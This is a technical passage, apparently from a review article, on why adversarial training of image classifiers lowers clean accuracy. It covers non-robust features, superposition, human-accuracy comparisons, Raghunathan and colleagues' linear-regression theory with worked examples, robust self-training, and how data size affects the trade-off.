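One objection was that a perturbation toward "deer" might slightly add features that a robust network also uses to recognize deer. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that these features account for a small amount of accuracy when the new labels are random. They can't easily explain the next-class result, where each picture's robust features mainly indicate the wrong class.

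*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) also examines the definition of these features. Suppose we add a useful robust feature to a fragile one that carries no information. The sum is still correlated with the label, but an attacker can reverse that correlation by changing the fragile part. The sum therefore counts as a useful non-robust feature, although removing the fragile part would not lower accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but reply that networks trained on the relabeled pictures wouldn't have generalized if all non-robust features were of this kind.

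*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) raises a different challenge. It reports that a network trained on unmodified images with entirely wrong labels also generalized to the original test set. Wallace argues that the relabeling experiment is a special case of learning from a trained network's errors. Those errors carry information about what the network has learned. When it labels a cat "dog", for example, it probably does so because something in the picture resembles a dog. A new network might recover some of that knowledge from the errors, even if the perturbations contained no useful patterns.

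In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fool one network without exploiting any pattern in the data. Ilyas and colleagues report that these perturbations don't fool other networks and that training on them does not produce a good classifier. What a new network learns therefore seems to depend on what the perturbations contain.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran's examples also limit the conclusion. Some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network, and learning to ignore a quirk should not lower accuracy. The untrained networks that Daniely and Mehalel studied are also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, even though they haven't learned any patterns. Nobody in this exchange measured how much of adversarial training's effect comes from removing quirks and how much from removing useful patterns.

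### Whiskers, noses and overlapping features

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and are not just static that happens to predict the label.

They trained networks on pictures relabeled so that the networks could learn mainly from non-robust features, then tested those networks on pictures rebuilt from a robust network's features. If the non-robust features were unrelated to anything the robust network used, accuracy should have fallen to chance. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, the network trained with random labels scored between 21% and 23%, while the one trained with systematically shifted labels scored only 11% to 14%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives about 11%, the network trained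 with random labels scored 24% to 31% and the one trained with shifted labels scored 22% to 24%.

So some non-robust features seem to be mixed up with robust ones, more clearly on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The effect is partial, since a standard network scored between 56% and 80% on the same rebuilt CIFAR-10 pictures. People use whiskers and noses too, so "patterns people do not use" may be too strong. A network may respond to a piece of whisker so small that a faint perturbation can change its response. Losing such fine detail could help explain why adversarial training lowered accuracy so much on the bird species that Redgrave and Czajka tested.

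Li and colleagues doubted that non-robust features are real features. They argued that a pattern which captures something about what images contain should help with more than one learning task. They built robust and non-robust datasets as Ilyas and colleagues had, then trained networks on them with and without labels. The methods without labels were contrastive learning (matching altered copies of the same picture), masked image modeling (filling in hidden patches), and diffusion (removing added noise). To measure what each network had learned, they trained a linear classifier on its features and compared the accuracy with that of a network trained on ordinary images.

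On Tiny-ImageNet, supervised networks trained on the non-robust dataset kept 64.5% of their usual accuracy, compared with 14.1% for diffusion and 7.4% for contrastive learning. All three methods kept between 77.5% and 88.0% when trained on the robust dataset. Perturbations transferred well between supervised networks of different designs but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that work only for a particular kind of training.

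The comparison may understate how useful the non-robust features are. Most of what is visible in the non-robust pictures comes from the random starting image, which is unrelated to the label. Without labels, nothing in training pushes a network to learn the faint patterns instead of modeling that image. Even if these features are shortcuts, they could still explain the loss of accuracy. A shortcut that predicts the labels of new test images raises clean accuracy, so a network that stops using it may become less accurate, even if the shortcut helps little with other tasks.

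### Does the fragility come from how networks store features?

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose superposition as an explanation that depends less on the images. In superposition, a layer with 20 units represents more than 20 features by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This works well as long as few features are active at once, but each active feature adds small false signals to the others.

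An attacker can make the false signals add up. Suppose 50 unrelated features each overlap by 0.1 with the "dog" feature. Raising each one by 0.1 raises the "dog" signal by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, although nothing doglike has appeared in the picture.

Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the number of features they represented. In ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the researchers had to measure superposition indirectly, using sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a network's activity into individual features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately, and Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition.

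On this account, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because a network with less superposition can represent fewer features, and the ones it drops need not be fragile in themselves. Gorton and Lewis also suggest that networks learned from the relabeled pictures because the perturbations contained mixtures of useful features. But they did not test whether the drop in superposition accounts for the lost accuracy, and they have no way to change superposition directly in a large network. The account is a plausible alternative, but so far there is little evidence that it explains the loss of clean accuracy.

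### Are standard networks more accurate than people?

Human vision is evidence that a system can be both robust and accurate, but only up to the level of accuracy that people reach. Tsipras and colleagues note that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore.

A common estimate of human accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 94%, based on a sample of the images that Andrej Karpathy labeled by hand in 2011. The experiment by Bartoldson and colleagues allows a more generous estimate of 96% to 97%, if their raters would get no images in the test set wrong other than the 300 to 400 unaltered ones they mislabeled.

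| CIFAR-10 classifier | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person (Karpathy's estimate) | About 94% |
| Three people (upper estimate from the raters above) | 96–97% |
| Best standard network | 99.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10, standard training | 95.37% |
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarial training at 8/255 | 86.40% |
| Most robust network on RobustBench | 93.68% |

The best standard network is more accurate than people on either estimate, so human accuracy is no reason to think that a robust network could reach 99.50%. The last 2.5 to 5.5 points may depend on patterns that no robust classifier can use.

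However, accuracy gained from patterns people do not use explains little of the loss in ordinary comparisons. Adversarial training lowers the WideResNet-28-10's accuracy by 9.0 points, and at most 1.4 of those are above the lower human estimate of 94%. The other 7.6 points are below that estimate, so people can reach that level of accuracy on unaltered images. The most robust network has nearly closed this gap and is about as accurate as Karpathy was.

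A network's advantage over people does not have to come from fragile patterns. It was trained on 50,000 labeled examples from the same collection and may have learned how the dataset's makers classified doubtful cases. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss predictive patterns because their eyesight is not sharp enough or because the patterns are spread across the whole image. A pattern that people miss for either reason need not be fragile.

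The usual human figure for ImageNet is a top-5 error, which counts an answer as wrong only if none of five guesses is correct. Russakovsky and colleagues reported an error of 5.1% for a person who had practiced on the task and then labeled 1,500 images. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported a slightly lower error, 4.94%, for a standard network. We can't compare these error rates directly with those of robust networks, because the RobustBench figures are based on one guess. With one guess, the most robust ImageNet network in Bunzel's comparison has an accuracy of 78.80%, and the best standard one has an accuracy of 91.0%.

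People also make many of their mistakes on ImageNet because they don't know the categories. The dataset has 118 classes of dog, and most people can't name that many breeds. Someone who learned them would presumably score higher with no change in eyesight or robustness, so the 5.1% human error rate isn't a limit on what robust vision can achieve.

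## How can correctly labelled extra examples make a model worse?

Patterns that people don't use explain little of the usual loss of accuracy on ordinary images. In 2020, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed another explanation, which doesn't depend on fragile patterns. They proved that adding examples to a training set can raise a model's error on ordinary data, even if every added label is correct and a model exists that makes no errors, with or without perturbations.

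A correctly labelled example rules out only wrong models, but if many wrong models remain, adding it can lead the learning method to pick a worse one than before.

### Choosing the smallest weights

The proof concerns linear regression, where a model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products to predict a number. The correct answers are calculated from a fixed set of true weights, with no noise. If there are more weights than training examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit every example exactly, and the learning method determines which set the model uses.

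Minimum-norm interpolation chooses the exact fit whose squared weights have the smallest sum. In effect, it sets to zero any part of the weights that the examples don't determine. This is a natural rule to study because ordinary training follows it. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) point out in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that gradient descent on the squared error of a linear model converges to this solution if the weights start at zero.

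The clean error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the correct answer on new inputs. Suppose the input numbers average zero and vary independently, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃. Write θ* for the true weights and θ̂ for the learned ones. Then

$$L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta) = \lambda_1(\hat\theta_1-\theta_1^*)^2 + \lambda_2(\hat\theta_2-\theta_2^*)^2 + \lambda_3(\hat\theta_3-\theta_3^*)^2$$

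A mistake in a weight therefore costs more if the corresponding input varies more. Minimum-norm interpolation ignores these variances and treats all weights alike.

### An example with three weights

Let the true weights be (1, 0.1, θ₃), and let the first two inputs have variances of 0.1 and 1. The only training example is the input (0, 0, 1), whose correct answer is θ₃. It reveals the third weight and nothing about the others, so the learned weights are (0, 0, θ₃). They are wrong by 1 and 0.1, and the clean error is

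$$0.1 \times 1^2 + 1 \times 0.1^2 = 0.11$$

Now add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct answer, 1.1. The first two weights must now sum to 1.1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. The learned weights are (0.55, 0.55, θ₃), each of the first two is wrong by 0.45, and the clean error is

$$0.1 \times 0.45^2 + 1 \times 0.45^2 \approx 0.223$$

The added example moved the first weight closer to the truth, from 0 to 0.55, but it moved the second from 0 to 0.55 when the correct value is 0.1. The second input varies ten times as much as the first, so the damage outweighs the benefit. If both variances are 1, the same example helps:

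| Training data | Learned weights | Clean error, variances 0.1 and 1 | Clean error, variances 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) only | (0, 0, θ₃) | 0.11 | 1.01 |
| (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) | (0.55, 0.55, θ₃) | 0.223 | 0.405 |

For any true weights with a positive sum, the clean error rises exactly when

$$\lambda_2(\theta_1^* - 3\theta_2^*) > \lambda_1(3\theta_1^* - \theta_2^*)$$

With the true weights used here, this happens whenever the second input's variance is more than about 4.1 times the first's.

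If we set θ₃ to 1.1, the added example makes the model more robust but less accurate. Both inputs then have the same correct answer, so (1, 1, 0) is a consistent perturbation of (0, 0, 1). The model trained on both inputs doesn't change its output under this perturbation, while the model trained on only one changes its output by 1.1. If an attacker applied the same change to every input, the first model's error would stay at 0.223 and the second's would rise from 0.11 to 1.32.

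### When is added data safe?

Raghunathan and colleagues' first theorem gives the change in error for any number of weights and examples. Take the part of the true weights that the original data leave undetermined, and split it into v, which the added data reveal, and w, which remains unknown. With Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how much the inputs vary and how they vary together,

$$\text{error without added data} - \text{error with added data} = v^\top \Sigma v + 2\,v^\top \Sigma w$$

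A negative value means that the added data made the model worse. The first term on the right is the benefit of learning v and is never negative. The second can be negative, because the error from not knowing v may have been offsetting another error, and learning v removes that offset.

In the example, v is (0.55, 0.55, 0) and w is (0.45, −0.45, 0). Before the addition, they nearly cancel in the second weight, leaving a mistake of 0.1 there. After the model learns v, only w remains, and the mistake in that weight grows to 0.45. The first term is 0.333 and the second is −0.446. Their sum is about −0.113, which means the error rises by that amount, from 0.11 to 0.223.

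It follows from the theorem that any one of three conditions makes added data safe. One is that the inputs vary equally in all directions. The theorem's second term is then zero, since v and w are perpendicular, and minimum-norm interpolation has the right inductive bias because the norm and the clean error both weight all directions equally. Another is that the original and added examples together determine every weight, so that w is zero. The third is that only one example is added and it lies along an eigenvector of Σ, a direction in which the inputs vary independently of the perpendicular directions. In our example, adding (1, 0, 0) would determine the first weight without changing the second, and the error would fall to 0.01.

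Whenever the variances differ, adding data raises the error for some combination of training data, added data and true weights. But the error can rise a lot only if the true weights have a much larger norm than the weights learned without the added data. The harm is therefore greatest when a simple rule already works well and the true rule is more complicated.

The effect can also occur when the learning method minimizes the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of their squares. Suppose the true weights are (1, 1, 1). Trained only on the input (1.5, 1, 0), whose answer is 2.5, the method learns the weights (1.67, 0, 0), which also give the correct answer of 2.5 for (1.5, 0, 1). If we add the input (0, 1, 1.5), whose answer is also 2.5, the learned weights become (0, 2.5, 0), which predict 0 for (1.5, 0, 1). If (1.5, 0, 1) is more common than the added input, the average error rises.

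### How a local fit spoils the global one

Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a staircase function. The correct answer for an input t is t rounded down, so 4 and 4.5 both have the answer 4. Most inputs are whole numbers, and a few are slightly above a whole number. The model is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, and training picks the curve with the least total curvature that passes through the training points.

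Suppose the training inputs are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the correct answer for each is the number itself. The curve with the least curvature through these points is a straight line, which is wrong between whole numbers but right at every whole number, including those outside the training set. It predicts 9 at 9. Adding the input 4.5 with its correct answer, 4, forces the curve to bend. Beyond 4.5 it continues straight in its new direction, slightly downward, because a straight line has no curvature. It now predicts about 3.2 at 9 instead of 9.

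The curve became more accurate near 4 and much less accurate far from it, because correcting a small local detail disturbed a broad trend. In the theorem, broad trends correspond to directions in which the inputs vary a lot, so mistakes in those directions add a lot to the error. In one version of the problem, the ratio of the error with added data to the error without it grows at least in proportion to the square of the number of steps.

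Raghunathan and colleagues had used a similar staircase in 2019 to rule out a different explanation, that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy only because neural networks are hard to optimize this way and training fails to find the best fit. Their problem had a convex loss, which has no false minima where an algorithm could get stuck. The robust model minimized the worst squared error over each training point and its perturbations, plus a penalty for curvature.

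With 40 training examples, robust training produced a staircase-shaped curve that did badly on new inputs, while standard training produced a nearly straight line that did well. The researchers chose the best curvature penalty separately for each method and sample size, so bad tuning doesn't explain the difference. Adding randomly chosen perturbations instead of the worst ones also made the model worse. With enough data, the robust model became more accurate than the standard one.

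They designed the distribution to exaggerate the effect, putting most of the probability on the first five steps. The result also depends on the slope of the staircase. When they made the staircase flat, the robust function was as simple as the standard one, and adversarial training lowered the error by averaging out noise in the answers.

### Robust self-training

If local fitting makes a model worse by disturbing a good global fit, one remedy is to preserve the global fit. Robust self-training does this with unlabeled data. It first trains a standard model on the labeled examples and uses it to label the unlabeled inputs. It then trains a second model adversarially on both sets. Several groups proposed the method in 2019 to improve robust accuracy, and Raghunathan and colleagues later gave a reason to expect it to improve clean accuracy too.

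For linear regression, they studied a version that chooses the weights θ that minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x^\top\hat\theta_{\text{std}} - x^\top\theta)^2\big]$$

which is the average squared disagreement with the standard model on unlabeled inputs. The weights must also fit the labeled examples exactly and give the same output for every input and its perturbations.

In our three-weight example, with θ₃ = 1.1, the standard model has the weights (0, 0, 1.1). To resist the perturbation, the first two weights must again sum to 1.1. But the method now minimizes 0.1θ₁² + θ₂² instead of θ₁² + θ₂², so it puts most of the total on the first weight, where the same difference from the standard model adds only a tenth as much to the quantity being minimized. The result is (1, 0.1, 1.1), which matches the true weights.

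That perfect score results from the particular numbers in this example. If the true second weight were 0 and θ₃ were 1, robust self-training would learn about 0.91 and 0.09 for the first two weights. Its clean error would be 0.009, still well below the standard model's 0.1.

The general proof is an application of Pythagoras. The weights that satisfy all the constraints form a flat surface, and the true weights lie on it. Robust self-training finds the point on this surface nearest to the standard model, with distance measured by disagreement on the data. The standard model, this nearest point and the true weights form a right triangle:

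$$L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{std}}) = \|\hat\theta_{\text{std}}-\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}\|_\Sigma^2 + L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}})$$

The squared distance on the right can't be negative, so the robust model's clean error is at most the standard model's. Perturbations don't change the robust model's output, so its robust error equals its clean error. The proof assumes noiseless answers, consistent perturbations and an infinite supply of unlabeled inputs, which amounts to knowing Σ.

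### Results on CIFAR-10

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabeled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 came from. The table compares it with other methods at a budget of 8/255. The robust accuracies come from a PGD attack, not AutoAttack, so they are probably somewhat too high.

| Training method | Unlabeled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
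|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust consistency training | 500,000 | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training improved both robust and clean accuracy, but clean accuracy only rose from 87.3% to 91.8%, still 3.4 points below standard training. Standard self-training is a fairer comparison because it used the same unlabeled images, without any attack. It reached 96.4%, which makes the gap 4.6 points. The guarantee for linear regression evidently doesn't carry over to this network at this perturbation budget.

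Some of the improvement in clean accuracy may come from the way training images were weighted rather than from the unlabeled images. Robust self-training gave equal weight to unaltered and attacked images, whereas the 87.3% baseline seems to come from training on attacked images alone. When Tsipras and colleagues made a similar change without extra data, clean accuracy rose by about five points, but robust accuracy fell by more than four. With robust self-training, robust accuracy rose by almost 13 points, so the unlabeled images must have helped.

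At small budgets the method did better. Using a smaller network, a WideResNet-40-2, Raghunathan and colleagues measured these clean accuracies:

| Training budget | Standard | Adversarial | Robust self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 94.63% | 94.15% | 95.58% |
| 2/255 | 94.63% | 92.69% | 95.15% |

Here robust self-training beat standard training, as the theorem predicts. Robust accuracy also rose, from 85.59% to 88.74% at 1/255 and from 77.87% to 83.50% at 2/255. However, the standard network was trained without the unlabeled images. If those images had raised its accuracy by 1.2 points, as they did for the larger network, it would have scored about 95.8%, slightly higher than robust self-training.

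### From linear regression to deep networks

The theorem applies to any fixed features computed from an image, but a deep network learns its features during training, and adversarial training changes them. A network also minimizes cross-entropy rather than squared error, and nobody knows exactly which functions its training tends to produce. A WideResNet has no Σ or w that researchers could measure to check whether the same cancellation occurs.

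In both the theory and the networks, the problem arises when many functions fit the training data. In the 2019 experiments, standard and adversarial training both fitted every training image, so the data did not determine which function a network learned. The loss of clean accuracy also shrinks as the training set grows. Both findings suggest that learning from limited data contributes to the loss, but they do not distinguish the theory from other explanations based on limited data.

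The failure of robust consistency training is more specific evidence. This method requires the network to give stable answers on the unlabeled images without specifying what those answers should be. Its clean accuracy was 83.2%, slightly below that of TRADES without extra images. Robust self-training with TRADES, which also used the standard network's answers, reached 89.7%. More stability on more images was apparently not enough, and copying the standard network helped, as one would expect if adversarial training disturbs a good global fit. The experiment can't show that a preference for small weights causes the disturbance.

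Donhauser and colleagues identified a limit of the linear theory, which is that minimum-norm regression without noise recovers the true weights if training includes every consistent perturbation. A perturbation is consistent here only if it is perpendicular to the true weights, so all such perturbations together determine the weights' direction, and the labeled examples determine their size. The harm in our example therefore depends on adding only one perturbation. Adversarial training usually allows perturbations in any direction, which causes a different problem because a linear regression model can no longer fit the perturbed examples exactly. The theorem therefore doesn't describe ordinary adversarial training even for linear regression. The staircase may be a better guide to networks, since a network that learns the right answers all around one training image can still be wrong elsewhere.

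In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022), Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang proved a related result for classification. In their model, one input number has a fixed value for each class (+6 for one and −6 for the other in their simulations), and thousands of others are pure noise. The attacker may change only the informative number, and never by enough to reverse its sign, so every label stays correct.

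With few examples, a classifier can separate the training data by their noise almost as well as by the signal, and training weights each by how widely it separates the examples. An attack that can shift each example by up to 4.5 shrinks the signal from 6 to 1.5, so the classifier relies on it a quarter as much relative to the noise. For 50 examples with 10,000 numbers each and noise of standard deviation 1, the formula gives an error on unperturbed examples of roughly 0.5% after standard training and 26% after adversarial training. Adversarial training lowers even robust accuracy in this case.

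The same kind of harm occurs here without regression or squared error, but the attack is unusual. An ordinary ℓ∞ attack can change the noise as well, which would penalize a classifier for relying on that noise. To look for the effect in photographs, Clarysse and colleagues used perturbations that people can see, such as a black 2 × 2 square on a CIFAR-10 image. With small training sets, adversarial training against these squares gave lower robust accuracy than standard training.

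Later work also supports the idea that a harmless inductive bias can become harmful under adversarial training. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) studied linear classifiers under ℓ∞ attacks, which shift a score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Gradient descent keeps the sum of squared weights small, which can leave the sum of absolute values large. In some of their simulations, different training algorithms generalized about equally well without an attack, but gradient descent did much worse under attack. Their experiments with deep networks suggest that the choice of algorithm matters more as ε grows. These results concern robust accuracy, so they support the explanation for clean accuracy only indirectly.

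Extra examples can also do harm when there is no attacker. The theoretical paper *Gaussian and Non-Gaussian Universality of Data Augmentation* (2022) gives a case in which augmentation makes regression worse even when each input is a single number. *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (2022) finds that, in linear models with more weights than examples, augmentation can help or hurt depending on how it changes the variances of the inputs.

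Unequal variances can also cause a loss of clean accuracy that no amount of data removes. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves this for a simple type of network that classifies points from overlapping Gaussian clouds. The most accurate classifier relies heavily on directions with little variance, where the classes are easiest to tell apart. An attacker can make the classes hard to tell apart along those directions, so adversarial training shifts weight to other directions, which lowers clean accuracy. Because the clouds overlap, a perturbation can move a point to where the other class is more likely. Raghunathan and colleagues exclude such perturbations, and their prediction that the loss disappears with enough data depends on that exclusion.

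## Would more data or larger networks remove the loss?

If networks lose clean accuracy because they learn from too few images, the loss should shrink as the training set grows. Two groups tested this, and their results seem to conflict. Raghunathan and colleagues saw the loss on CIFAR-10 shrink as they added training images. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when there were few training images but lowered it when there were many.

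| | Tsipras and colleagues | Raghunathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | MNIST, CIFAR-10, Restricted ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
| Usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 1/255 or 2/255 |
| CIFAR-10 training images | Subsets, up to all 50,000 | 1,250 to 50,000 |
| Images the network trains on | Attacked only | Attacked and unaltered, with equal weight |

Tsipras and colleagues saw the benefit of adversarial training mainly on MNIST, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. They suggest that when a network has only a few handwritten digits to learn from, training it to ignore small pixel changes helps. Even on MNIST, the benefit may depend on the setup. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues also varied the number of training images on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and found that standard training usually gave the best accuracy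 on ordinary images.

On CIFAR-10, one group saw the loss appear as the data grew, and the other saw it shrink. Both could be right if the loss first rises and then falls as data is added.

### Weak and strong attackers

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, studied how an adversarially trained model's clean error changes with more training data. In their simplest setting, each example is a single number with mean μ in one class and −μ in the other, and the attacker can shift it by up to ε. They describe three regimes. More data always lowers the clean error when the attacker is weak (ε well below μ), but eventually raises it when the attacker is strong (ε of at least μ). For attackers between these strengths, the error falls, rises for a while and then falls again as data is added.

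The formula for the trained weight at the start of Min and colleagues' proof seems to be wrong. For one positive example at 0.5 and a budget of 1, it gives the most negative weight allowed, although a weight of zero has a lower worst-case loss. With the correct weight, the weak and strong regimes remain, but the temporary rise between them disappears. They also saw such a rise in a simulation with a different classifier, so it may occur in other problems.

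Their theorem follows one model's error, whereas both CIFAR-10 experiments compared two models. We can make the same comparison in their problem. With μ = 1, a standard deviation of 2 and weights of at most 1, adversarial training adds this much to the average loss on unaltered data:

| Training examples | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
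| 64 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Against the weak attacker, the extra loss rises and then falls toward zero as the training data grows. It rises at first because the standard model improves quickly, while the robust model's weight is zero whenever its estimate of μ is smaller in magnitude than the budget. Against the strong attacker, more data brings that estimate closer to 1, which is below the budget of 1.5, so the robust model's weight ends up at zero.

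So Tsipras and colleagues may have seen the rising part of such a curve and Raghunathan and colleagues the falling part. The difference in budgets is consistent with this, since in this problem the extra loss peaks later when ε is closer to μ. But this doesn't explain the early benefit on MNIST, because adversarial training never helps in this problem, and nobody has shown that CIFAR-10 networks follow such a curve.

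A second classification problem from Min and colleagues shows how more data can lower accuracy. The data lie in a row of columns, each with a positive point slightly above a line and a negative point the same distance below it. A boundary along the line classifies every point correctly. But if the attacker can move a point farther than the distance between the two points in a column, the learner must push the boundary below the negative point to protect a positive training point in that column. It then misclassifies the negative point, so each newly sampled column adds another mistake.

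On CIFAR-10, extra data reduced but did not eliminate the loss at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. Raghunathan and colleagues added 500,000 unlabeled images to both standard and adversarial training, using robust self-training for the adversarial model. Clean accuracy rose for both, and the gap between them narrowed from 7.9 to 4.6 points. The larger loss on CIFAR-100 is also consistent with a shortage of data, since it has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10, although having more classes may matter in other ways.

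### Why robustness can need more examples

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning can require far more data than ordinary learning. In their model, each example is a list of d numbers. One class has a fixed pattern θ* as its mean, the other has −θ*, and every number has independent noise with standard deviation σ. The entries of θ* are about 1 in magnitude, and σ may grow in proportion to d^(1/4), so a single number is weak evidence of the class.

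One labeled example is enough to train an accurate classifier. The learner uses the example as the classifier's weights, reversing its sign if it came from the second class. The noise in the weights is unrelated to the noise in a new example, so most of the noise cancels when the classifier multiplies each weight by the matching value in the new example and adds the results.

An attacker can stop it from cancelling. As with any linear classifier, the attack moves the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and noise makes those values larger. Take d = 10,000, σ = 5 and a pattern whose entries are all 1 or −1. After one example, the weights have an average size of about 4, most of it noise. Averaging several examples removes much of the noise:

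| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | Under 0.01% |
| 4 | Nearly 100% | 29% |
| 16 | Nearly 100% | Over 99.99% |

In general, the number of examples needed for robustness grows like ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues showed that no learning algorithm can do much better. An attacker who has seen the same training examples as the learner can subtract the best estimate of the pattern from every example of the first class and add it to every example of the second. The two classes then look identical to anyone who knows only the training data. When there are few examples, the entries of that estimate are small enough to stay within the perturbation limit ε.

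This theorem explains low robust accuracy better than it explains a loss of clean accuracy. The classifier that averages 16 examples is also more accurate on unaltered data than the one-example classifier, so making it robust does not reduce its clean accuracy.

The experiments also suggest that the training sets are too small for robustness in particular. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that fitted its training images even under attack, but on test images its robust accuracy was only 47%, compared with a clean accuracy of about 87%. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did.

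### A case where robustness needs exponentially more data

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a problem in which the shortage does reduce clean accuracy. Each example has many features that are +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule φ assigns a label to every combination of them. One further feature equals the label multiplied by a tiny number δ:

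$$y = \varphi(x_1, \dots, x_{d-1}), \qquad x_d = \delta\,y$$

A standard learner can classify every example correctly using only the last feature. An attacker can set that feature to zero, so a robust learner has to ignore it and learn φ. The function φ is itself a perfectly accurate and robust classifier, but because it is arbitrary, knowing the label of one combination doesn't help predict the label of another.

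For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 of the large features, which have 4,194,304 possible combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them. The robust learner can only guess on the rest, so it gets about 50.6% of new examples right, with or without an attack. The standard learner gets 100% of unaltered examples right. With 20 million training examples, the training set would cover more than 99% of the combinations, and the difference in accuracy would nearly disappear. Each additional feature doubles the number of training examples needed.

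In the synthetic distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, fragile features also predict the label best, but the robust feature is sometimes wrong, which no amount of data can correct. Here the robust features completely determine the label, and the only difficulty is learning from them.

Prach and Lampert also give an upper limit on the data needed. If some classifier withstands every change of up to δ per pixel, then 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^d training examples, where d is the number of pixel values in an image, are enough to classify images reliably by copying the label of the nearest training image, even under perturbations of up to δ/2. If the distances that Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 held for all images, this limit would be 37 followed by 3,072 zeros. A good learning method should need far fewer examples, but the size of the limit shows that knowing only that the classes are separated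 is little help.

### Does CIFAR-10 resemble this problem?

Prach and Lampert looked for directions that predict the label even though CIFAR-10 images vary very little along them. They split the images into 3,072 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Then they trained standard networks on images rebuilt from only some of the components.

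| Components kept | Share of the variance | Test accuracy, standard network |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | About 72% | About 43% |
| 513–3,072 | About 2% | About 85% |
| 2,049–3,072 | 0.02% | About 39% |

A network can therefore learn a lot from variations that make up 2% of the total. The 16 largest components are much less useful for new images, although the standard network learned to classify over 99% of its training images from them.

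When Prach and Lampert kept only components 1–16 and 513–3,072, a standard network reached 86% accuracy on test images, while a robust one reached 35% robust accuracy. This matches their invented problem, in which the large features are hard to generalize from and a robust network can't use the small ones. But they had to remove components 17–512 to get this result, and a robust network probably learns mostly from those.

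Their robust networks are also unusual because they are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that no change to the input can change the output by more than the ℓ2 length of that change. This gives a guaranteed level of robust accuracy without any attack during training. On subsets of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set raised guaranteed robust accuracy by about five points at an ℓ2 budget of 0.14. Longer training helped less. These results support the idea that robust learning is limited by a lack of data, but they don't measure how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

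### Rare examples and robust overfitting

Some photographs resemble few others in the training set. If the set contains only one picture of a hairless cat, a network may have to memorize that picture to recognize other hairless cats. Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that networks need to memorize such examples to reach the highest accuracy, because a large dataset contains many kinds of rare picture.

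Adversarial training makes it harder to memorize an unusual training image, such as a picture of a hairless cat, because the network must also label every perturbed version correctly. If the network fails to fit the picture at all, it loses accuracy on the few test images that resemble it. Many such losses could noticeably lower accuracy on ordinary images.

The simplest form of this account conflicts with the evidence from large networks. The CIFAR-10 networks of Schmidt and colleagues and of Raghunathan and colleagues fitted the training images under attack, presumably including the rare ones, but were still less accurate than standard networks on new images. Another possible explanation is that a robust network memorizes a rare example in a way that doesn't carry over to similar pictures.

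The account is more plausible for small networks. The WideResNet-40-2 that Raghunathan and colleagues used in their experiments with subsets of CIFAR-10 could fit attacked training images only when the perturbations were no larger than 2/255.

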